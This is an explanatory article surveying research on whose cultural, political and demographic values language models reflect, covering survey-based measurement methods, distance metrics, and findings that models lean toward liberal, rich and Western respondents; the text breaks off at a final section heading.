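# Whose values pretrained language models absorb: cultural, linguistic and demographic skew

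## How language models take in opinions, and how these are compared with people's

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, including books, news articles, encyclopedias, forum threads and product reviews. People argue in that writing about God, guns, taxes and how children should treat their parents, and a program that learns to continue the writing also learns to continue the arguments. Some writers infer that language models thereby pick up human values. But some people have written far more of the text than others, so the values a model learns may depend on how much of the text comes from each country, language and class.

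Researchers have mostly studied language models' opinions with a tool from social science, the opinion poll. They ask a model the poll's questions and compare its answers with those of the people polled. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) worked out much of this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They use "opinion" as shorthand, because in their view a model has no opinions of its own and its answers reflect those of the people who helped make it.

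### Base models and tuned models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in real text.

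Suppose the training text contains many sentences that begin "In my view the death penalty is", and that 60% of them continue with "wrong" and 40% with "just". Training usually penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. A model that predicts 60/40 then has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 90/10 has an average loss of 0.98. Training therefore favours matching the shares of each opinion in the text, regardless of which opinion is correct.

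A model that has gone through this stage alone is a base model. It only continues text, so given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, since either can follow a question on a web page. A tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further, on demonstrations, preferences or rewards, so that it acts as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic does this. Developers feed in dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjust the model so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on tuned models.

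A chatbot's opinions have several possible sources. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list the people involved: those whose web pages went into the training text, often without their knowledge; the annotators who label data and rank a model's outputs; and the developers, who decide, among other things, which text is good enough to train on. When a tuned model gives a liberal answer about abortion, any of them could have shaped it. A base model's answer could come only from the writers of the text and the developers who selected it, so base models are especially important for claims about what models learn in pretraining (the first, predictive stage).

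### One model, many authors

The people who wrote the training text disagree with one another. Andreas uses a toy encyclopedia to show how a model learns from such text. A third of the encyclopedia's writers believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one writer. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labels showing who wrote them, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

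The network then produced articles in nearly the same proportions as the types of author on the committee. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. The network's internal state also represented the type of author it was imitating. A simple classifier could identify the type with 98% accuracy from that state at the fifth proposition of an article. When Andreas manually set the state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what the network then produced was A-type.

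This network as a whole has no coherent view of its small world. Its output depends on the text it is continuing. Marks and colleagues make the same point about full-sized models, comparing them to a novelist who has to keep track of many characters' beliefs and aims. To continue a forum thread well, a model needs some representation of each participant. The same base model can therefore continue a sermon as a believer and an atheist's blog as an atheist.

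It makes little sense, then, to look for a single set of values in a base model. Researchers can instead study its default view, the opinion or cultural setting it produces when the prompt names no group, country or culture. They can also study steering, which is how well the model takes on a group's views when the prompt or a change to its internal activations pushes it that way. Skew in the training text affects the default most directly. If A-type authors had written 80% of Andreas's encyclopedia, a well-trained network would have produced A-type articles about 80% of the time. On the web, nobody sets these proportions, and people who write more account for more of the text.

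### From a survey question to an opinion distribution

Santurkar and colleagues took survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One is about how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The options are "A great deal", "A fair amount", "Not too much" and "Not at all", and respondents may also refuse to answer. To test a model, the researchers write out the question with lettered options and end the prompt with "Answer:", so that the natural next token is a letter. They then record the probability the model gives each letter.

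In their illustration, an OpenAI model was instructed to answer as a Democrat. The natural logarithms of its probabilities for the four options were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating these gives about 0.55 for "A great deal", 0.45 for "A fair amount" and around a millionth for each of the others. The researchers divide each probability by the total so that the shares sum to one, and handle refusals separately. The resulting shares are the model's opinion distribution on the question. The human counterpart is the share of respondents who chose each option.

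Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count its answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) drew 100 free-text answers to each question without showing the options, then had a second language model match each answer to one of the options. For base models, they wrote the prompt as an interview transcript that breaks off where the participant would reply. They instructed tuned models to simulate a participant and, if the researchers had no particular group in mind, to reflect "the full range of American opinion". This method is close to what users see, and it avoids any bias a model has toward a particular option letter. However, the matching adds a source of error, since the second model agreed with a human annotator in 74% of the cases they checked.

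Researchers can also ask a model for the percentages directly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models state a distribution, such as 25% for A, 20% for B, 45% for C and 10% for D. They also tried an intermediate method, in which the model writes 30 answers in a single response.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. Meister and colleagues told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability it assigned to the token for heads was far from the chance given in the prompt. It came much closer when asked to state the distribution or write out 30 flips. In opinion surveys too, the tuned models they tested described a group's views more accurately than they simulated them. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks for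 models, shows the same gap for most general-purpose models. A model may therefore look close to the public or far from it depending on how a researcher measures its opinions.

The sampling temperature also affects how often a model gives each answer. Before drawing a token, a program can raise each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to sum to one. At T = 1, a 60/40 split between two answers stays the same. At T = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69/31. At T = 2, the split flattens to about 55/45. As T approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0 in favor of the more likely answer.

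Setting the temperature to zero is common because it gives stable answers. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and varied the wording of the prompt instead of repeating it. A temperature of zero is reasonable for finding a model's most likely answer, but it doesn't show the spread of its answers, since a model that had perfectly absorbed the views of a public split 60/40 on a question would give the majority's answer every time.

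### Measuring the difference

Suppose now that people split 40/30/20/10 over the four options of the gun question, and that two models give the answers below. (The figures are invented.)

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model X | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model Y | 20% | 30% | 20% | 40% − 10% = 30% |

Both models assign 20 points too few to "A great deal". Model X assigns those points to "A fair amount", the next option on the scale, and Model Y assigns them to the option at the far end.

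Total variation distance is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |H(i) − M(i)|

where H(i) and M(i) are the human and model shares for option i. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Model X it is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) = 0.2. For Model Y it is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.2), which is also 0.2. The measure takes no account of the order of the options.

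Wasserstein distance does. It is the least share of answers, times the number of scale steps they must move, that turns one distribution into the other. For K ordered options one can compute it from running totals:

W = Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ | Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ (H(j) − M(j)) |

For Model X the running differences are 0.2, 0 and 0, so W = 0.2, because a fifth of the answers have to move one step. For Model Y they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so W = 0.6, because a fifth of the answers have to move three steps. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure to distinguish such cases. If everyone answered "A great deal", a model that always answered "A fair amount" would be closer to people's answers than one that always answered "Not at all", but the total variation distance would be 1 for both.

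They then turn the distance into an alignment score, 1 − W/(K − 1), averaged over questions, where 1 is a perfect match. Model X scores 0.93 and Model Y 0.80. These scores mean little without the score for blind guessing as a baseline. Putting 25% on every option would score 0.83 here, better than Model Y, and its total variation distance would be 0.2, the same as for both models. An even spread is hard to beat when the public is divided. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, attribute one model's oddly high alignment with Mongolia to this effect, because Mongolian opinion was nearly uniform.

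Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is zero when every answer is the same and highest when answers are split evenly, at 2 bits for four options. The people's answers in the table have an entropy of about 1.85 bits, and the 55/45 distribution from the Democrat prompt has about 0.99. Dividing by the maximum puts questions with different numbers of options on one scale from 0 to 1. Entropy does not depend on which answers people favor, so a public split 10/20/30/40 has the same entropy as one split 40/30/20/10.

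### The people on the other side of the comparison

Researchers usually compare models with Americans by using the American Trends Panel, a group of adults whom Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), Pew mails invitations to a random sample of household addresses and weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, religion, party and other traits. In August 2026, 5,166 of the 5,602 panelists it approached took part. But most people invited to the panel never join, and the response rate is 3% after counting everyone lost at each stage. The survey results are also estimates, and they are less precise for small groups. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points for the full sample and 7.5 for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later. Santurkar and colleagues drew 1,498 questions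 from 15 of the panel's polls and compared models with 60 demographic groups.

For global comparisons, researchers use the World Values Survey, which has repeatedly asked people about morality, religion, politics and family since 1981. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, it has covered over 120 countries that are home to almost 90% of the world's population. Fewer take part in any given period; Tao and colleagues found 95 countries and territories in the three waves between 2005 and 2022.

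The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed such answers into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies near the bottom give more weight to religion, authority and the traditional family, and those near the top are more accepting of divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

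Ten survey items determine a country's position on the map. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, national pride, and two indices, of post-materialism and autonomy. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of these answers along which respondents differ most, and the first two combinations become the axes. Researchers can place a model on the map by having it answer the same ten questions, then measure its distance from each country.

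The map is convenient, but in Tao and colleagues' reconstruction its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers, so two people at the same point may still disagree about a good deal. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also describes the drift of richer and better-educated populations towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression". One can use the coordinates without accepting that a model in that corner has better values than one outside it.

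The societies in that corner are mostly those that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, labelled WEIRD: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. They criticized psychology for drawing conclusions about humans in general when 96% of its subjects came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Those subjects were also often outliers in comparative studies. The worry about language models is similar, except that the unrepresentative sample is web text rather than undergraduates. However, the label combines five traits, and we cannot tell from a model's closeness to WEIRD countries alone which of them is responsible.

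### Knowing, expressing and acting on values

A language model can know a group's values without expressing them or acting on them, just as a historian can describe the doctrines of the Inquisition without holding them. Knowing a group's values means being able to state accurately how its members answer a question. A model may also express values in its own answers to such questions, and may act on values in tasks other than answering questionnaires, such as advising a user about an ageing parent, ranking job applicants or writing a story about a wedding.

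In practice, knowing and expressing can give different answers. When Liu and colleagues asked three tuned models to predict the opinions of particular groups, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of World Values Survey questions. Liu and colleagues call the token probabilities "behavior" because they determine which option the model picks, but picking an option is still answering a survey, so it counts as expressing.

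How a model acts is harder to determine. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their behavior, which is part of the reason for running it. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models, because the process that produces a model's answers may differ greatly from the one that produces a person's.

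## Surveys of Americans: which groups the models resemble

Santurkar and colleagues took the questions in their dataset, OpinionQA, from polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Some are plainly political, such as whether the government should run a single national health insurance system. Others are about everyday life, such as whether respondents trust their spouse with money or think organic vegetables are healthier. The 60 demographic groups come from 12 traits: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, attendance at services, party, income and political ideology.

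Santurkar and colleagues put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Some were base models, including OpenAI's davinci, one of the original GPT-3 models. Others were tuned on human feedback, including AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, which are closely related to the first ChatGPT. The prompt contained only the question and its options, so the results show how each model answers by default.

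### Distance from the public as a whole

A model's representativeness is its alignment score against the whole American public. All 60 groups scored higher than any of the nine models. The education company DeepLearning.AI gives the main scores in its summary of the research, *The Politics of Language Models*. The last column below converts each score into the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale of a four-option question.

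| Compared with the US public | Score | Steps on a four-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Average demographic group | 0.949 | 0.15 |
| Least representative group | 0.865 | 0.41 |
| davinci (base) | 0.791 | 0.63 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.700 | 0.90 |

Most of the models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Text-davinci-003's answers were further from the public's than davinci's were, even though tuning was meant to bring models closer to what people want.

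These comparisons slightly disadvantage the models. Each human group is part of the public it is compared with, and its members disagree among themselves, which brings the group's opinion distribution closer to the public's. A single person would score much lower. If the public splits 40/30/20/10 over four options, someone who always picks the most popular answer scores only 0.67 on that question. A low score can therefore mean that a model leans towards unusual opinions or that it gives one answer where the public is divided, and both seem to be true of text-davinci-003.

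### Which groups came closest

The base models from both companies resembled much the same groups, with answers closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that this is because the models all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitate similar pools of writers.

I would be cautious about that explanation, since it isn't obvious why web text should favor people on low incomes.

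Another possibility is that these early base models were poor at multiple-choice questions. Some put, on average, as little as 30% of their probability on the option letters, and scattered answers will look closest to the groups whose members are most divided. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes evidence that political survey answers can become statistically random once researchers correct for a model's tendency to pick options in certain positions. However, when Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options shuffled and with different instructions, the scores dropped only slightly, and the ranking of the models and the groups they resembled stayed largely the same.

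OpenAI's tuned models instead resembled Americans who were liberal, well educated, on high incomes, and either not religious or belonging to a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. AI21's tuned model, however, still resembled a base model. Tuning on human feedback therefore doesn't necessarily make a model resemble educated liberals, and its effect may depend on how a company does it.

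Text-davinci-003's lean toward Democrats was also small compared with its distance from both parties. *The Politics of Language Models* scored the model's closeness to Democrats at 0.718 and to Republicans at 0.679. Both parties were much closer to the general public than the model was to either party.

Much of that distance came from how concentrated the model's answers were. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, a level no large group of Democrats would reach. To see whose opinions the model was exaggerating, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's real answers with a temperature of 0.001, which puts almost all the weight on the most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers matched these sharpened versions of liberal and moderate opinion, so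 they reflected the most common answers in those groups but not the disagreement within them.

A researcher who looked only at majority answers would have called the same model highly representative of Democrats. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which uses OpinionQA to compare pairs of groups by party, education and religion, warns that majority answers can also make two groups of people appear further apart than their full answer distributions do.

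People aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services had low scores with every model, whether base or tuned.

### OpenAI's annotators

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the people OpenAI had paid to train them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing its method, includes a voluntary survey of these annotators. Of the 19 who replied, about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white.

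The resemblance is suggestive, but it is based on very little data. OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), so fewer than half of them answered the survey. Only 17% of those who gave a nationality were American, while 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. The survey did not cover income, religion or politics, so we cannot learn from it whether the annotators were liberal or well off by American standards.

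OpenAI also chose its annotators partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the company compared their choices with the researchers' labels, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. A lean that seems to come from the annotators could therefore come from the researchers who selected and instructed them. Of the prompts for which annotators ranked outputs, only about 8% were requests for opinionated content and 1% for a moral judgment. If this training changed the models' politics, much of the effect probably came from judgments about other things, such as what makes an answer helpful or harmless.

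The annotators' ages can't fully explain the poor match with older Americans either, since the base models matched them poorly without any annotators.

### Answering as a member of a group

A model with a skewed default might still represent other people well when a user asks it to. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups on 500 questions, chosen because the groups often disagree about them. They presented the group to the model as the model's own answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biography, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept the result from whichever method worked best, so the results somewhat overstate how well the models do.

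Every model except the smallest, ada, generally moved closer to the groups. The improvement was modest, though, and about the same for each group, so the original inequalities remained. A model that started out closer to liberals than to conservatives became somewhat better at imitating both, and was still better at imitating liberals. With this help text-davinci-003 reached 0.767 against Democrats and 0.748 against Republicans, which is lower than the score of the least representative human group against the public. (The questions differ, so the comparison is only rough.)

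The models' leanings also varied by topic. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and calculated the share of topics on which the group a model resembled most was also the one it resembled most overall. A model closest to liberals overall, and on 15 of the 23 topics, would score 15/23, or 0.65. The actual scores were fairly low. Even text-davinci-002 and 003 were closest to conservatives on religion, although that topic has only 12 questions. People hold mixed opinions too, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but calling a model "liberal" describes an average across topics.

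### Age, income and education in newer models

All nine of these models are obsolete, but researchers still use the questions. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) calls OpinionQA a popular dataset for simulating people, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) uses OpinionQA's poll on economic inequality to test models including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Newer models can describe the opinions of American groups far more accurately than older models could imitate them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports how closely five models matched each group on OpinionQA when the models stated the percentages in words. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, a version of Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 for people aged 18 to 29 and 92.6 for those aged 30 to 49. Its scores differed more by education, at 88.8 for people who had not finished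 high school, 92.2 for those with postgraduate education and 93.7 for those with some college.

The pattern did not hold for every model. OLMo 2 7B, a much smaller model, was the least accurate overall and did best on the people with the least schooling, scoring 69.2. Averaged over the five models, the scores for the six education groups all fell between 82 and 84. Gaps this small suggest that recent models can roughly predict what Americans of different backgrounds think. The scores don't measure whose opinions the same models give when the prompt doesn't mention a group.

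The remaining errors seem to follow a pattern. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, on 84 policy questions. It found that the model's accuracy could be estimated in advance from the demographic group and the question alone. A pollster could use these estimates to decide when to distrust a simulated answer, but they also mean that the model is less accurate for some groups than for others.

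### The political lean of newer models

There is more evidence on politics. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four measures, partly because multiple-choice tests are so unlike normal chatbot use. Most of the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

The first measure compared the models' writing with speeches in the US Congress. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans favored, such as "balanced budget" and "illegal immigrants". The models then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and Rozado checked which party's phrases they used more. To test the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political bias.

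For the second and third measures, GPT-4o-mini classified the policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rated how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. The fourth measure used three political orientation quizzes, which each model took ten times.

All the chatbots used language closer to that of Democrats, and their policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning. They also tended to write more warmly about public figures on the left. On average, their quiz scores were left of center on both economic and social questions. Base models leaned mildly left on the first three measures and scored close to the center on the quizzes. On the combined index, every base model was less biased than the least biased of the 20 chatbots.

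If that difference is real, most of the political lean in these chatbots comes from tuning and only a little from pretraining. But Rozado points out that base models often produce incoherent text, and this noise could make a stronger lean look mild. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare base and tuned versions of the same model on the same questions.

Each measure also defines neutrality differently. Phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than "fiscal year", which would make an ordinary writer look slightly Democratic. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, which ranked among the most left-leaning of the 20 chatbots, so its ratings of what is centrist may be off. The designers of a political quiz choose where its center lies, a problem Santurkar and colleagues avoided by comparing models with actual respondents. Still, the four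 measures have different weaknesses and all place the chatbots on the left, so the result is unlikely to be entirely an artifact.

Later studies using other methods mostly had similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed eight chatbots in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative ideals to +100 for the most liberal. Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that the result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment by Röttger and colleagues in which models wrote English texts about debated issues and took positions much closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research in which people who rated chatbots' answers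 on American politics perceived a leftward slant across various models.

Developers can change this lean. Rozado's comparison included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. Each was tuned on politically slanted text and moved in the intended direction. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 24 models in which most chatbots gave left-of-center answers, though researchers could steer them to any part of the political spectrum.

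### Larger models and a German voting test

Evidence from Germany suggests that the leftward lean extends beyond American politics and may grow with model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested several freely downloadable models on the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website that helps Germans find the party closest to their views. The models answered "yes", "neutral" or "no" to each of the 38 political statements the site listed before the 2025 federal election.

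For each statement, a model gets 1 point if it gives the same answer as a party, ½ if only one of them is neutral and 0 if their answers are opposite. Its agreement with the party is the average of these points. The researchers then gave each party seats in an imaginary parliament based on how much the model agreed with it. They placed the parties from left to right in the order they sit in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament: the Left at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the far-right AfD at 1. The model's score is the average position of the seats.

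In an invented example, a model agrees 70% with each of the first three parties, 50% with the Christian Democrats and 40% with the AfD. If seats are proportional to agreement, its score is (−70 − 35 + 0 + 25 + 40) / 300, or about −0.13, which the researchers would report as 13% to the left. A model with a score of this size agrees with the left clearly more often but still agrees with the right on many statements.

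Every model leaned left. The lean averaged 9% in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% in those with 32 billion, and 22% in larger ones. Meta's newer Llama 3 models scored about 3 percentage points further left than their Llama 2 equivalents. The average lean was slightly greater when the original German statements were translated into English (15.0%, compared with 13.5% in German). DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored within 2 points of a comparable American one.

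The scale puts the Greens at the exact center because of where they sit, so a model could move closer to the Greens without its score moving left. The parliament that Germans elected leaned right on this scale, so the models were further from German voters than from zero.

The link with size is also less certain than it looks from the averages, because the sample was small and its largest models were all from the Llama series. Rozado's ranking offers a partial check. The Llama 2 chatbots with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters ranked 4th, 9th and 11th from least to most left-leaning, and the larger Llama 3 model also leaned further left than the smaller one. But among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the small Haiku ranked 13th, further left than the large Opus in 8th place. Exler and colleagues think the training data is the most likely source of the lean, but they tested models that had already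 been trained to follow instructions, so larger models could have absorbed more of it during either pretraining or instruction tuning.

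## Surveys across countries: where models fall among the world's cultures

The United States and Germany are both rich Western democracies. A model that leans somewhat to the left of their voters could differ far more from people in Jordan or Ethiopia. Surveys of Americans or Germans can't show that, so several groups of researchers have compared models with people in dozens of countries at once.

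### Which countries come closest

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that pollsters had asked in many countries. Of these, 2,203 came from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question is whether men make better business executives than women. Another is whether employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

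The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of its tuned models. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and most of the human feedback came from North Americans. But Anthropic had also tuned it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers didn't know beforehand how these influences would combine.

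For each country, they compared the share of respondents who chose each option with the model's probability for that option. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the distance is

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σᵢ P(i) log₂[P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σᵢ Q(i) log₂[Q(i)/M(i)] )

Like total variation distance, it runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the options.

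By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from those people's answers. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

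Durmus and colleagues think the likely cause is the mostly English text and feedback. They also varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. If the North American raters had produced the lean, more of their feedback should have strengthened it. This suggests that the lean comes from the pretraining text or from something in tuning that takes effect early.

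Also in 2023, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues) gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The study drew 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

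Atari and colleagues then tested whether the resemblance fades steadily with cultural distance. For each nation, they measured how closely the model's answers matched people's average answers by correlating the two across all the variables. They compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The model tended to match culturally distant nations less closely (r = −.70), and distance accounted for about half of the variation in the match (0.70² = 0.49).

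The resemblance extended beyond opinions to how the model grouped words. In one task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two most closely related. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. Atari and colleagues gave the model 20 of these sets and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. The closest matches were people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

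### Western or rich?

The match with the GPT model's answers correlated even more strongly with national income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and the United Nations' Human Development Index, at .85 for both. Wealth may therefore matter more than being Western.

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?*, a study for the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, tried to separate the five traits in "WEIRD". They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 questions on social values and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those from 64 countries and territories. They classified each country as Western or not, and measured the other traits by average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, income per person and a rating of political rights.

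Each trait was individually associated with a closer match. When Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, only income and being Western remained significant. Income had the larger standardized coefficient (−0.47, compared with −0.32 for being Western), where negative means a shorter distance. The result for being Western was barely significant (p = .047), and the five traits are too closely related to separate very reliably with 64 countries. Still, both studies suggest that researchers would miss much of the skew if they only compared the West with rich countries in East Asia.

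Qi and colleagues also looked for signs that the training text was responsible. The number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how well the model matched it. The percentage of people online didn't explain the advantage of rich or Western countries, but a rating of internet freedom explained part of that advantage. These measures are indirect, because a country can have many internet users whose writing rarely ends up in a model's training text.

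### The GPT models on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues compared more countries using far fewer questions. They placed five GPT models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, on the Inglehart–Welzel map together with 107 countries and territories. They added data from the European Values Study, which asks the same questions, to those from the World Values Survey. The table shows the distances for the four newest models, in the map's own units. (For scale, GPT-4o and Uruguay are about 1.6 apart.)

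| Model | Nearest | Farthest | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, Iceland, New Zealand (0.86–0.98) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 |

All five models leaned towards self-expression by similar amounts. They varied more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular, but OpenAI has published too little about its training to confirm this.

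The models' large distances from Jordan partly reflect where the countries nearest to the models are on the map. Sweden is near one edge, so anyone who answers like a typical Swede will be far from Jordan.

The prompts called for this position even less than a neutral prompt would have, because they told the models to answer as "an average human being", a "typical person", a "world citizen" or something similar. An accurate answer would have been near the world average, not near Finland, which has fewer than six million people. Atari and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked the GPT model for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as WEIRD people tend to do, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles.

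### Frontier models in 2026

The Economist tested 25 much newer models on the World Values Survey for a June 2026 briefing. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from the briefing, most models landed in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map and were generally more secular and self-expressive than the Western democracies there. GPT-4o was very close to Finland in Tao and colleagues' test, but many of the models in The Economist's test seem to lie beyond any real country.

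The models also differed a good deal from one another. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tunguz (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were next to each other and furthest towards self-expression. OpenAI's GPT-4o and China's DeepSeek R1 were in nearly the same place. Yet R1 and DeepSeek's later V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values.

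A model's maker is therefore a poor guide to its position. Tunguz attributes the gap between the DeepSeek models to different tuning choices, which is plausible, but DeepSeek could also have changed its pretraining text between the two releases. The map may also exaggerate the gap. Each position depends on ten survey items, so a different answer about the importance of God could move a model a long way even if most of its other answers stayed the same. The lean towards self-expression is better supported, since both The Economist's test and Tao and colleagues' found it in most or all of the models.

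Grok was the main exception, high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country. But the Grok models were as socially liberal as the others when The Economist gave the models questions from a regular survey of American voters. The two results may be compatible, because the map covers religion and national pride, while the American questions covered matters such as affirmative action, which every model except DeepSeek V3.2 favored.

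Training text can matter a lot. In The Economist's test, Talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931, rated God as extremely important and answered that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". It also put more weight on law and order than any of the frontier models.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also found evidence of a Western lean, using a different type of test. They asked a multilingual model for moral and civic judgments in several languages, and its answers most closely matched those of people in WEIRD countries.

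### Whose values Chinese models express

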